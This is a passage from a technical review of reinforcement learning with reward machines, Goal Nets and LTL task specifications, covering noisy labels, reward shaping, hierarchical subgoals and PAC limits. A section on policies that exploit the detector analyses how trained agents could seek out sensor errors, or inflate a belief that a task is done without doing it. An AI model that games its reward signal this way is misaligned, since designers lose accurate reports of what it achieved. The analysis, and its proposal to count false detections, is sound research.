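1. **Record noisy traces.** At each step, the program stores a probability for every proposition, such as 0.65 for coffee and 0.0001 for the office. It also learns for certain whether the episode ended in success, in failure or in neither.
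2. **Sample ordinary traces.** The program draws ten ordinary traces from each noisy one by tossing a weighted coin for every proposition at every step. A coffee detection with a probability of 0.65 appears in six or seven of the ten on average. The program then deletes empty sets and immediate repeats.
3. **Learn a machine.** An inductive logic programming system called ILASP searches for logical rules that fit the examples. It minimises the length of the rules plus a penalty for every example that the machine gets wrong. Traces that turn up often carry larger penalties, so ignoring a rare, odd trace can cost less than adding a rule to explain it. The program also adds examples generated from the previous machine, so that valid but rare paths don't disappear.
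4. **Train the policy.** The network receives the observation and the belief. Its reward is the increase in the probability of the accepting state minus the increase in the probability of the rejecting state. A shaping bonus, averaged over the belief, rewards progress towards the accepting state.
5. **Relearn if necessary.** After each episode, the program compares the final belief with the known outcome. The error is −log p, where p is the probability that the belief gave to the true outcome. Without noise, a single trace that doesn't fit would prove the machine wrong. Here it may only be a sensor error, so ILASP runs again when the average error exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a p of about 55%. Training of the policy then starts afresh.

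The experiments used two environments. In the office grid, the agent had to deliver coffee, deliver coffee and mail, or visit four places in order. In WaterWorld, the agent was a ball floating among twelve moving coloured balls and had to touch certain colours in a set order. Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, an earlier method that learns reward machines but treats every label as correct, and with a network with memory but no reward machine.

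| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Succeeds at every noise level | Good without noise, much worse with it | Never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail | Succeeds at every noise level | Good without noise, much worse with it | Fails |
| Four places in order | Succeeds, but less reliably at the highest noise level | Good without noise, fails with it | Fails |
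| Red, green, blue | Succeeds at every noise level | Good without noise, much worse with it | Learns much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Succeeds at every noise level | Much worse with noise | Learns more slowly |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | Succeeds at every noise level | Fails even without noise | Makes no progress |

A fourth agent used a handcrafted machine with the same kind of belief. Prob-IRM mostly matched this agent's final performance, but took longer in the office because it first had to find the machine. ISA's failure on the last task is weak evidence about the effect of noise. Parac and colleagues attribute it to their training set-up, which gave ISA so many examples at once that its search ran out of time.

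The sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 that Parac and colleagues report are probabilities that a detection is correct, like the 0.65 above, so the noise is milder than it looks. With two coffee machines on 108 squares, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%. Even the noisiest sensor in the main experiments was therefore better than the one in the worked example. Only the sensor for the first proposition of each task was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where both the coffee and mail sensors were.

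When all the sensors had a confidence of 0.8, agents did well at visiting up to three places in order, began to struggle at four and got much worse at five. Long tasks leave few clean examples to learn from, because the chance that a sampled trace keeps every correct detection is about a half for three detections (0.8³) and a third for five (0.8⁵). In another test, simple trained classifiers replaced the simulated sensors on the coffee task. Their average F1 scores, which account for both missed and false detections, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the proposition. With these classifiers, both Prob-IRM and the handcrafted machine settled at suboptimal performance, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse.

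Surprisingly, Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine on the coffee task when every relevant sensor was noisy. The handcrafted machine can jump from u₀ straight to the accepting state if the coffee and office sensors fire together. At each step, a little probability moves to the accepting state this way, until the program ends the episode as if the agent had finished. In the machine Prob-IRM learned, this probability builds up more slowly. That makes the learned machine better for training with these sensors, but it also means a designer shouldn't read it as a plain statement of the task.

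Prob-IRM also makes two strong assumptions. First, the probability of each proposition must depend only on its own sensor. Fog or bad lighting would violate this by affecting several detectors at once. Second, the program must always receive correct information about whether the episode has ended and whether the agent succeeded. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable if a supervisor, such as a person, can judge the result. For a coffee delivery, someone can often do this by looking at the desk. But the method can tolerate errors about the subgoals only because it relies on perfect detection of the overall goal.

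Even perfect information about success may not be enough to recover the designer's goal. If the agent can only reach the office by passing the coffee machine, every trace that reaches the office is a success. As Parac and colleagues explain, Prob-IRM would then learn a reward machine that requires only reaching the office and leaves out the coffee.

### Tracking progress when the labels are uncertain

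Sometimes the designer has the right reward machine and only the labels are uncertain. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of tracking the machine state in this situation. During training, the agents received the true rewards but had to infer the propositions from an imperfect detector.

The simplest way is to round each label to true or false and run the machine as usual, but this can go wrong. In one environment, an agent with only a forward-facing camera drives along a road to fetch a package and must not run a red light. If it reverses through the intersection, it cannot see the light, and because the light is red less than half the time, the label "ran a red light" always rounds to false. Agents that used rounding learned to reverse through the intersection, even on red.

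The belief update from Prob-IRM avoids this problem because it keeps the uncertainty. In the traffic environment, agents that used it faced the light and waited for green. But the update treats every label as independent of the ones before. Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with a robot that has to dig up gold and deliver it, but cannot tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose a square has a 0.3 probability of containing gold. After k digs there, the update gives a probability of

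1 − 0.7ᵏ

that the robot has found some. This is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The true probability is still 0.3, since either every dig on that square yields gold or none does.

In the third method, temporal dependency modelling, a network with memory predicts the machine state from everything the agent has observed so far. It can learn that a second dig on the same square adds nothing. In all four environments, agents using this method performed about as well as agents given the true labels. Li and colleagues also prove that, when the agent cannot observe the whole state, the other two methods may be unable to produce the correct belief even with the best possible detector.

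This accuracy requires a lot of labelled data. For each of the three larger environments, Li and colleagues recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, which came to 3.7 million steps in one environment, and labelled them with the true propositions and machine states. A simulator can produce such labels for free, but a robotics team would have to pay people for them, and would need a new network for every new reward machine. A general-purpose model might reduce the cost of the detector. In the traffic environment, GPT-4o could name the colour of the relevant square nearly as well as a detector trained for the task. However, its answers only work with the first two methods, because they concern single propositions and not the agent's progress.

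Parac and colleagues chose the independent update for Prob-IRM because the more accurate method needs true labels in training, and they acknowledge the loss of accuracy. If the agent stands still on one square and the coffee sensor fires three times in a row, the probability of u₁ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. The final value is wrong whatever causes the sensor's errors. If the sensor always misreads certain squares, the second and third detections add no information and the probability should stay at 0.65. If the errors are random each time, three detections are very strong evidence and the probability should be above 0.999.

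### Learning the detector, or doing without one

Unlike Prob-IRM, the neural reward machines of Umili and colleagues assume that the designer knows the machine but has no labelling function. A neural network looks at each image and outputs a probability for every symbol. At first, these probabilities are little more than guesses. The program feeds them through the machine with the same kind of belief update and calculates the reward the agent should have received. It then compares this with the actual reward and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. Umili and colleagues report that agents trained this way outperform deep reinforcement learning agents that cannot use the machine.

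The rewards may not determine what the symbols mean, though. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid inspired by Minecraft has to visit a pickaxe, a patch of lava and a door, in any order. The task treats all three alike, so a network that swaps "pickaxe" and "lava" still predicts every reward correctly. Umili and colleagues call such a solution a reasoning shortcut and provide an algorithm that finds all the shortcuts a given task would allow even with unlimited data. The swap is harmless in this task, but it would matter a great deal if a designer reused the same detector to enforce "never touch lava".

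Training on several tasks could help, because a swap that fits one task may contradict another. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) applies neural reward machines to agents that follow many LTL formulas. It also addresses the original method's known difficulty learning from rare rewards. A single reward at the end of a long episode gives little information about which image showed which object.

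Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the labelling function altogether. They object that standard training environments output only a state and a reward, so someone has to write a labelling function for each environment and keep extending it for new tasks. In a symbolic reward machine, the condition on each transition refers directly to the variables in the state. Instead of "at the coffee machine", a condition might be

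x ≥ 2 ∧ x < 3 ∧ y ≥ 6 ∧ y < 7

The designer can write these conditions or let a program find them. The program starts with a one-state machine and compares the machine's rewards with those from the environment. Whenever they differ, it stores the episode as a counterexample. A constraint solver then searches for the smallest machine that reproduces every reward in every stored episode, filling in the numbers in a template such as "x lies between b₁ and b₂". Krug and Neider report that the method performs as well as existing reward machine methods and better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

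The approach suits environments whose variables already mean something, such as coordinates or speeds. With a camera, the variables are the brightness values of pixels, and no simple range of brightness corresponds to an open drawer. Two keys would also be awkward, because the target can lie on any square of the room and "at target" would need a separate pair of ranges for every square. A template that compares the agent's coordinates with the target's would solve this, but someone would have to think of it. The method is also unsuitable for noisy rewards. It must match every reward exactly, so one wrong reward can make the solver build a more complicated machine or leave it with no solution.

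### Policies that exploit the detector

When the reward comes from the detector, training can teach the policy to seek out sensor errors, which the calculations so far treat as chance. The coffee sensor's 1% false-positive rate could come from occasional errors on all 106 squares without a coffee machine, or from an error every time on just one of them. An agent that wanders at random would produce about the same error rate in both cases. But in the second case, if the misread square is three steps away and the coffee machine is ten, a policy that goes to the misread square earns the subgoal reward sooner, so training will favour it. The same sensor will then be wrong in almost every episode, and a check that uses it will wrongly show that the agent nearly always gets its coffee.

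The closest measured behaviour comes from Li and colleagues. In the gold task, agents that used the independent update dug again and again on the same squares, which raised their belief that they had gold but not their chance of having any. In another task, an agent had to make sure that three chores in a kitchen were done before it left the house. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done at the start, and the agent could only find out by going in. While it waited outside, the update gave each chore a probability of

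1 − (2/3)ᵗ

of being done after t steps, which is 98% after ten. The agents wandered around outside the kitchen and left the chores undone.

These agents raised the belief that the task was finished without doing the work. Li and colleagues based the training rewards on what had actually happened, so the agents got no reward for a false belief. They failed because a misleading input made it hard to learn when the task was finished.

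A policy trained on true rewards can learn to avoid situations where the detector is unreliable. In a third task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour, and the detector was least certain near the distance that counted as touching. Agents trained with each of the three methods learned to succeed, although only temporal dependency modelling tracked the machine state accurately on random behaviour. Li and colleagues think the agents coped by driving closer to the pillar, where the detector was more reliable.

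Prob-IRM is more exposed because its rewards come from the belief, so the agent can earn reward from a false detection or by standing still while the belief rises. Parac and colleagues write that the inflated belief had minimal practical impact in their experiments. However, their simulated sensors had the same error rates everywhere, so a policy could not exploit a square that was misread more often than others. The trained classifiers could have misread some squares more often, but the learning curves for that test don't show whether false detections attracted the agent.

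To find out, researchers could count false detections in the trained policy's own episodes and compare the rate with that of random behaviour. A large increase would suggest that the policy had learned to trigger the detector's errors, and they could then retrain the detector on those episodes. Li and colleagues did something similar in the traffic and kitchen tasks, updating the detectors throughout training with data from the policy. Counting false detections and retraining the detector both require true labels for at least a sample of what the trained agent does.

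## Training a policy on one goal model

Once a labelling function can determine which propositions are true, the designer can use the goal model in training. One way is to run a reward machine alongside the environment and give the machine's current state to the policy. Leung and colleagues instead divided the agent into two networks, one that chooses the next subgoal from the goal model and one that carries it out.

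### Adding the machine state to the policy's input

Because the reward is Markov once the policy also receives the machine state u, Toro Icarte and colleagues can use standard learning algorithms without changes. A deep Q-network takes u as an extra input, and training moves the Q-value of the chosen action towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′)

where u′ is the machine's next state and the maximum is over the next action a′.

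So far the machine serves only as a memory. But a program that has the whole machine can also work out what reward a step would have earned from any other machine state. Suppose the agent walks onto the desk before it has found any coffee. The program stores this step twice:

| | Machine state before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| What would have happened with coffee | u₁ → u_A | 1 |

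The network can learn the way to the desk from the second record before the agent has delivered anything. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). Like hindsight relabelling, it needs an off-policy algorithm. It is valid because the machine state doesn't affect how the environment responds to an action. They prove that CRM with a table of Q-values still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Deep Q-networks have no such guarantee, with or without the extra records.

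An earlier version, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses the same idea but trains a separate Q-function for each machine state. In WaterWorld, the environment with the moving coloured balls, the two versions performed about equally well.

The extra records help most when the agent often achieves one subgoal while pursuing another. In one experiment, a simulated robot cheetah had to run back and forth between two points as many times as it could in 1,000 steps. With CRM, it completed nine laps on average by the end of training. The same learning algorithm without the extra records was still no better than random after 30 million steps. In another task, the cheetah had to pass a series of points in order and earned its main reward only at the last one. CRM was unreliable in this task because no record could contain that reward until the cheetah had reached that point.

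Two keys is also a poor fit. The grid shows whether a door is open, so a step taken with the yellow door closed gives no useful information about the machine state "yellow door open". According to Leung and colleagues, this is why QRM gained nothing from sharing experience in their experiment.

### Shaping the reward

Sharing experience doesn't help an agent that never reaches a reward at all. Such an agent needs a bonus for progress. As Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is called the potential, leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps:

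Σ γᵗ · (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel out. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions don't affect it. Every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potential from the reward machine. They treat the machine as a tiny environment in which the agent can make any proposition true at will, find the best possible return v(u) from each machine state, and set Φ = −v(u). In their version of the coffee task, the episode also ends without reward if the agent breaks a decoration. With γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 before the agent has coffee and 1 afterwards, which gives these bonuses:

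| Step | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Wandering without coffee | 0.09 |
| Getting the coffee | 0 |
| Wandering with coffee | 0.1 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1, on top of the usual reward of 1 |
| Breaking a decoration | 0.9 without coffee, 1 with coffee |

Delivering the coffee is still the best policy under this reward function, even though the agent is also rewarded for breaking things. An agent that breaks a decoration on the first step collects 0.9 in total, and so does one that wanders without coffee forever (0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9). An agent that delivers the coffee collects 0.9 plus the discounted reward for the delivery. The designer can't give the bad ending a lower potential, because the proof requires all endings to have the same potential.

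The proof covers which policy is best, but not whether training finds it. Shaping sped up learning with plain Q-learning and CRM in two grid worlds, but in WaterWorld it made every method worse when one network had to learn ten tasks.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to follow an invisible path that they could discover only by stepping off it and being sent back. With a reward only at the end, five kinds of network with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. The researchers then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the best policy doesn't change. But the success rate of all five networks fell to zero, because the penalty discouraged the mistakes they needed to learn from. Adding a bonus for visiting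 new places raised the success rates to between 13% and 59%. This bonus is not of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the 1999 proof doesn't cover it.

Malegaonkar and colleagues also gave some agents a reward of 0.1 for each step forward along the path, and the networks with memory then succeeded in 26% to 75% of episodes. They succeeded in at most 7% when the agent instead received a small reward, about as often, for re-entering squares it already knew. Frequent subgoal rewards are therefore not enough unless they depend on the progress the agent is supposed to make.

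### Choosing subgoals with a second network

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried a hierarchical method, in which a separate policy learns each transition of the reward machine, such as "get coffee", and a higher-level policy decides which transition to attempt next. Each lower-level policy receives a reward as soon as it completes its transition, so it learns quickly. On the cheetah task with a series of points, where CRM was unreliable, this method did best.

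A policy that learns only to finish its own part of the task quickly doesn't take the next part into account. The coffee policy goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another one is on the way to the desk. The cheetah runs at full speed until it reaches the turning point, overshoots, and completes about six laps, compared with nine for CRM.

Leung and colleagues use a Goal Net in place of the reward machine, and a single goal-conditioned network in place of the separate lower policies. A training episode works as follows:

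1. **Choose a subgoal.** The goal selection network receives the state of the environment and the agent's current position in the Goal Net. It chooses among the goals that the arcs allow next. At the start of two keys, these are "yellow key" and "green key".
2. **Translate it.** A function written by the developers turns the choice into a target in the goal space, a short list of values chosen by the designer. In two keys, the list contains coordinates and whether the agent has each key and has opened each door.
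3. **Act.** The action network receives the state of the environment together with the current values in the goal space, a combination that Leung and colleagues call a goal-augmented state. It receives the target as a separate input. The network picks actions until the agent reaches one of the goals that the arcs allow, or the episode ends.
4. **Reward both networks.** The action network receives an internal reward of 1 if the agent reaches the chosen subgoal and 0 otherwise. The goal selection network receives whatever reward the environment paid in the meantime.
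5. **Store the experience.** The program adds relabelled copies for the action network, with the target changed to what the agent actually reached. For the goal selection network, it also records the goal that the agent reached, even if the network had chosen a different one.

Suppose the goal selection network chooses the green key, but the agent reaches the yellow one by accident. The action network gets no reward for "green key", but learns from the relabelled copy how to reach the yellow key. The goal selection network learns the yellow key's value from the rest of the episode. If the program had recorded "green key" instead, the goal selection network would have credited the green key with a success that the agent achieved by going through the yellow door.

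The goal selection network also has to account for how long each subgoal takes. Training moves its Q-value for a subgoal towards

R + γ^τ · max Q(next subgoal)

where τ is the number of steps the agent needed and R is the reward from the environment during those steps. Imagine a layout in which the yellow key is 5 steps away but its door is far off, so that the agent opens the door at step 50 and reaches the target at step 70. With the green key, the agent needs 25 steps to get the key, opens the door at step 40 and reaches the target at step 55. With γ = 0.99, the return from the start is about 0.39 for the yellow route and 0.49 for the green one. A well-trained network would therefore choose the green key, even though it is further away.

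### Exploring where the agent fails

Deep Q-networks explore by taking a random action with probability ε, and designers usually lower ε on a fixed schedule. Leung and colleagues found it difficult to pick a schedule for long tasks, so they tie ε to the agent's recent success rate σ at reaching the subgoal it is pursuing:

ε = ε_max − (ε_max − ε_min) · σ

The goal selection network sometimes makes random choices too. When it does, the probability of picking subgoal g is

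p(g) = (1 − σ(g) + ρ) / Σ (1 − σ(g*) + ρ)

The sum runs over all subgoals g* that the arcs allow, and ρ is a small number that gives every subgoal some chance. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts at the yellow key and 30% of its attempts at the green one. With ε between 0.05 and 1 and ρ = 0.05, the formulas give:

| Subgoal | Success rate | Probability of a random action | 1 − σ + ρ | Probability in a random choice |
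|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow key | 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.15 | 1/6 |
| Green key | 0.3 | 0.715 | 0.75 | 5/6 |

The agent practises the green key more often and experiments more while it does. This is sensible as long as practice helps. If the green key were behind a wall with no door, the agent's success rate at reaching it would stay at 0. The agent would then pick it as a goal in seven out of eight random choices, and move completely at random while pursuing it.

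### Three experiments

Leung and colleagues compared four agents. Two were the full method, GNet, and a version of it that gives the action network only the target, not the current goal-space values. The other two were adapted from earlier methods, QRM and the deep abstract Q-network (DAQN). DAQN also has two levels, but its upper level is a table of a few abstract situations defined by the designer, such as "has the yellow key, doors closed". To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave DAQN the choices from the Goal Net, the target coordinates and hindsight relabelling. They trained each agent five times and plotted the average reward.

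In the two-key task, each agent trained for 50,000 episodes, except QRM, which needed more. GNet learned fastest, and the version without goal-space values was slightly slower. DAQN settled at a lower reward. Leung and colleagues explain that its upper level has no information about where the keys and doors are, and both keys lead to the target in the same number of high-level steps, so it has no basis for choosing between them. QRM reached a higher final reward than DAQN but took much longer, which they attribute to the lack of hindsight relabelling.

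In the 3D building task with the blue and yellow markers, the agents received only first-person images and some coordinates. Both versions of GNet did about equally well, although the one without goal-space values was a little less stable. DAQN did worse, again because its upper level couldn't determine which marker to visit first. QRM learned faster than in the two-keys task because having only three movement actions made exploration easier.

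In AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes, the agent had to close the fridge and then switch off the light in one of 30 kitchens. The order never changed, so the goal selection network had nothing to learn and the experiment tested only the action network. DAQN now did about as well as GNet, which supports the explanation that DAQN's weakness was in its upper level. The goal-space values mattered more here, which Leung and colleagues suggest is because "close" and "switch off" do nothing unless the agent is near the right object. The agents were evaluated in the same 30 kitchens used for training, so the results don't show how they would do in a new one.

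The comparison with DAQN is more convincing because GNet and DAQN received similar help and differed mainly in the information available to the upper level. QRM differed from GNet in having one level, no subgoal selection, no relabelling and a different training reward. Most of its reward machines gave a reward of 1 for every goal along the way. In the example layout, rewards of 1 for the key, the door and the target give the yellow route a return of about 2.07 and the green route about 2.04. QRM would therefore learn the yellow route, which yields less of the environment's own reward. Leung and colleagues don't discuss whether this affected their results.

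The paper's motivation is alignment, making sure that an agent's goals match its designers'. But the experiments only measure how much reward the agents collect and how fast they learn. An agent that ignored the chosen subgoal and took whichever key it came across could still score well in two keys. The training algorithm already tracks how often the agent reaches the subgoal it is given. Reporting this rate for the evaluation episodes would have been a first test of whether the agent follows the goal model's subgoals.

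In the later thesis, *Towards human-level artificial intelligence agents*, Leung (2024) adapted the method to an agent that negotiates in conversation and had people evaluate it alongside ChatGPT. Leung found problems with how well people could control ChatGPT and argues that the Goal Net method reduces them. Control over a negotiation is closer to what designers care about than speed in a grid world, but measuring it still doesn't show which goal the network has learned.

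### When the subgoals are the problem

Dividing the agent into two levels creates a new way to fail, because the upper level can set a subgoal the lower level cannot reach. Yuan and Munoz-Avila (2021), in *Deep Goal Reasoning*, analysed the two-level design that Leung and colleagues based theirs on. If the lower level never reaches its subgoal and the episode has no other ending, the agent keeps trying forever. In two keys, the 300-step limit ends the attempt, but only after it has used up the rest of the episode.

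The goal selection network may also be slow to learn from such failures. The published algorithm stores the goal that the agent reached. If the agent reaches nothing new before time runs out, the algorithm stores its current position in the Goal Net, so the record doesn't count against the subgoal the agent missed. The network therefore learns how valuable a subgoal is once reached, but not how likely the agent is to reach it. This may have made little difference in the three experiments, where the agents could learn to reach every subgoal.

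Other researchers have dealt with unreachable subgoals directly. Núñez-Molina, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *Goal Reasoning by Selecting Subgoals with Deep Q-Learning*, trained a network to choose subgoals for a planning program in three video games. The network predicts how many steps the agent will need to finish the level through each subgoal. If the planner cannot reach a subgoal, or the agent dies there, training assigns that subgoal a plan length of 100 steps, so the network learns to avoid it. Ye and Yang (2021), in *Hierarchical and Partially Observable Goal-driven Policy Learning with Goals Relational Graph*, let the upper level choose only subgoals the agent can currently see.

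A subgoal can also be reachable but unhelpful. If someone has left the yellow door open in the two keys environment, the best route is to walk straight in, but the Goal Net's only subgoals are the two keys. Fixing the order of subgoals can be just as inefficient. To build a bridge in one Minecraft-like grid, an agent needs wood and iron, and an earlier description of the task prescribed which to fetch first. Toro Icarte and colleagues removed this requirement so that the agent could start with whichever was closer.

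Ye and Yang let the lower level stop before it reaches its subgoal if a better one comes into view. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the designer meant the subgoal as a suggestion or a requirement, which a Goal Net doesn't show. For example, the agent should skip the yellow key when the door is open if the key was only a suggestion for how to get in, but not if the designer wanted the agent to bring it along.

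A goal model can provide memory that the upper level of a two-level agent lacks. Yuan and Munoz-Avila describe a corridor in which the agent must visit the right end twice before going to the left end. They prove that a trained upper level that sees only the agent's location cannot solve this task, because it always chooses the same subgoal at the same place. In a Goal Net with separate circles for the first and second visits, the agent's position in the net records how many visits it has made.

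### Goals without a time limit

All three of Leung and colleagues' tasks end within a few hundred steps. Goals with no deadline, such as "never touch lava" or "eventually reach the target", put a limit on learning that no algorithm can remove.

Researchers often ask whether an algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC). The user picks two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps it needs must depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, and must not grow too fast. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always certain whether the formula is true.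 "Reach the target within 300 steps" meets this condition, but F target and G ¬lava don't.

A pair of nearly identical environments shows why. In each, the agent stands in a room with two buttons. One button opens the way to the target with probability p per press, the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The only difference between the environments is which button does which. Until something opens, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, and can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that the number of presses N must satisfy

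N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 presses if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p is unknown, no number of presses chosen in advance is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms for LTL goals and found that they needed more steps as p fell.

Alur and colleagues proved a weaker version of this result at about the same time. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) repeats their example, in which the goal is to stay in one state forever. Action a always stays there, and action b leaves for good with probability p. Even if p is one in a million, an agent that always chooses b will eventually leave, so its probability of success is 0, compared with 1 for an agent that always chooses a.

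The two actions have almost the same discounted return. If the agent earns 1 for every step in the state and γ = 0.99, the return is 100 for action a and 99.99 for action b. Discounted rewards allow PAC guarantees because an algorithm can ignore very rare events, which barely change the return. Ignoring them is acceptable for some goals, but a designer who writes "never" may care about those events.

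The simplest way to make an LTL goal PAC-learnable is to add a deadline, which many tasks already have. Another is to replace the goal with a discounted version. The long-run average reward in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* doesn't help, because it is not PAC-learnable either.

Perez and colleagues keep the original goal and assume some knowledge of the environment instead. Their algorithm needs to be given the recurrence time T, which is roughly how long the agent must run before we can tell from its behaviour so far what it will do forever. The algorithm builds a model of the environment by counting what happens after each action. Until it has tried an action often enough, it assumes that the action leads to certain success, so the best policy in this model makes the agent try unfamiliar actions. Once the best policy can only encounter familiar actions, the algorithm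 returns it. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Someone still has to supply T. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound for a designer who knows the smallest transition probability p_min and the number of states |S|:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

For ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 740 billion steps. The true recurrence time is usually far smaller, but a designer would need to know a lot about the environment to confirm this. The algorithm also counts visits to every state-action pair, which is practical for a small grid but not for camera images.

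## Training one policy to follow any goal in the language

Leung and colleagues trained a separate agent for each Goal Net, and most experiments with reward machines also train one agent per machine. If the designer later adds a patch of lava to avoid, training has to start again. Another approach is to train a single goal-conditioned policy that takes an LTL formula as its goal. During training, a program draws formulas at random. Afterwards, a person enters a formula that never came up, and the agent tries to satisfy it without more training, which researchers call zero-shot generalisation.

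The hard part is encoding the goal as input to the network. When the formula is fixed, the policy can receive the current state of the Büchi automaton that tracks progress on it. But the label q₃ means something different in every automaton, so what the policy learned about q₃ under one formula does not carry over to another.

### What training maximises

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, write the objective as

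π* = arg max E[ 1(τ ⊨ φ) ], with φ drawn from ξ and τ produced by π given φ

Here ξ is a probability distribution over formulas and τ is an episode. The term 1(τ ⊨ φ) equals 1 if τ satisfies the formula φ and 0 if not. The best policy therefore has the highest probability of satisfying a formula, averaged over ξ. This average can be high even if the policy always fails on some formulas. For example, if ξ is uniform over 100 formulas, a policy that always satisfies 95 and never satisfies the other five scores 0.95.

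To turn this into a reward, the program can pay 1 whenever the automaton visits an accepting state. Ordinary discounting then favours fast policies over reliable ones, as it did in two keys. Under a variant called eventual discounting, rewards shrink only from one accepting visit to the next, and the steps in between cost nothing. Jackermeier and Abate show that the policy with the highest return then falls short of the best possible satisfaction probability by at most

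2 · log(1/γ) · O

where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in episodes that fail. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the shortfall is at most about 0.10.

Despite this guarantee, Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they consider speed important. For the formula F target, eventual discounting gives the same return to an agent that arrives after 20 steps and one that arrives after 2,000. They accept that discounting every step may produce a policy that satisfies the formula slightly less often.

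### Four ways to give the goal to the network

Consider the formula ¬blue U (yellow ∧ F green), which means "avoid blue until you reach yellow, then go to green".

LTL2Action, a 2021 method by Vaezipoor and colleagues, gives the policy the whole formula. As Jackermeier and colleagues describe it, a graph neural network processes the formula's syntax tree, in which "until" is the root and the colours are the leaves. After each step, a program rewrites the formula to keep only what remains to be done, so once the agent reaches yellow, only F green is left. However, the network has to learn from rewards what "until" and "eventually" mean. The method also cannot handle endless tasks, because rewriting never completes G F green, so the agent never earns a reward.

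DeepLTL uses the automaton to handle the temporal operators. A program finds a path through the automaton that satisfies the formula and turns that path into a list of steps. Each step contains the sets of propositions that move the automaton along the path and the sets that would move it off the path. For the example, the list is "reach {yellow}, avoid {blue}", then "reach {green}". A small network encodes the sets at each step, a recurrent network combines the steps, and the policy receives the result. DeepLTL trains on random lists of this kind, so it doesn't need to sample whole formulas.

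GenZ-LTL, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), uses only the first item on the list. It gives the policy a single subgoal, such as "reach yellow, avoid blue", and replaces it when the automaton changes state. It also simplifies what the agent observes. In one of the paper's environments, a robot measures its distance to zones of each colour in every direction. GenZ-LTL gives the policy the distances to the colour the robot should reach and, for each direction, the shortest distance to any colour it should avoid. The policy no longer has to learn what "yellow" means, because the distances to the target colour always go into the same "reach" input.

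GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a constraint. DeepLTL's training signal combines progress and violations in a single number, so the policy can accept violations in exchange for progress. Guo and colleagues train a second value function, V_h, which estimates the worst violation still to come. A state counts as safe if V_h ≤ 0, meaning the policy can continue from there without touching anything forbidden. Training maximises the reward subject to V_h ≤ 0 where this is possible, and minimises V_h elsewhere. The constraint affects the policy during training but, unlike a shield, doesn't block actions afterwards.

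The fourth method, StructLTL, returns to lists of steps, but describes each step with Boolean formulas instead of sets.

### From a formula to an action in StructLTL

Jackermeier and colleagues first translate the LTL formula into a Büchi automaton. A depth-first search then looks for accepting runs, which are paths from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. For F red ∨ F G green, one run goes through red, and the other takes the jump and stays in green. Accepting runs are infinite, so the program repeats the cycle only a fixed number of times, two in their experiments.

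Each step of a run leads from an automaton state qᵢ to the next one, qᵢ₊₁. The program describes it with a "reach" formula β⁺ and an "avoid" formula β⁻, which satisfy

α ⊨ β⁺ ⇔ δ(qᵢ, α) = qᵢ₊₁

α ⊨ β⁻ ⇔ δ(qᵢ, α) is neither qᵢ nor qᵢ₊₁

where α is any set of propositions that can occur in the environment and δ is the automaton's transition function. In other words, β⁺ is true of exactly the sets that advance the run, and β⁻ of those that leave it. Avoiding every other state turned out to be too restrictive, so in practice β⁻ covers only the transitions that make success impossible or undo earlier progress.

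The program then simplifies both formulas. In the earlier example with four propositions, the sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} all advance the run. Written out in full, they are

- a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d
- a ∧ b ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d
- a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c ∧ d
- a ∧ b ∧ ¬c ∧ d

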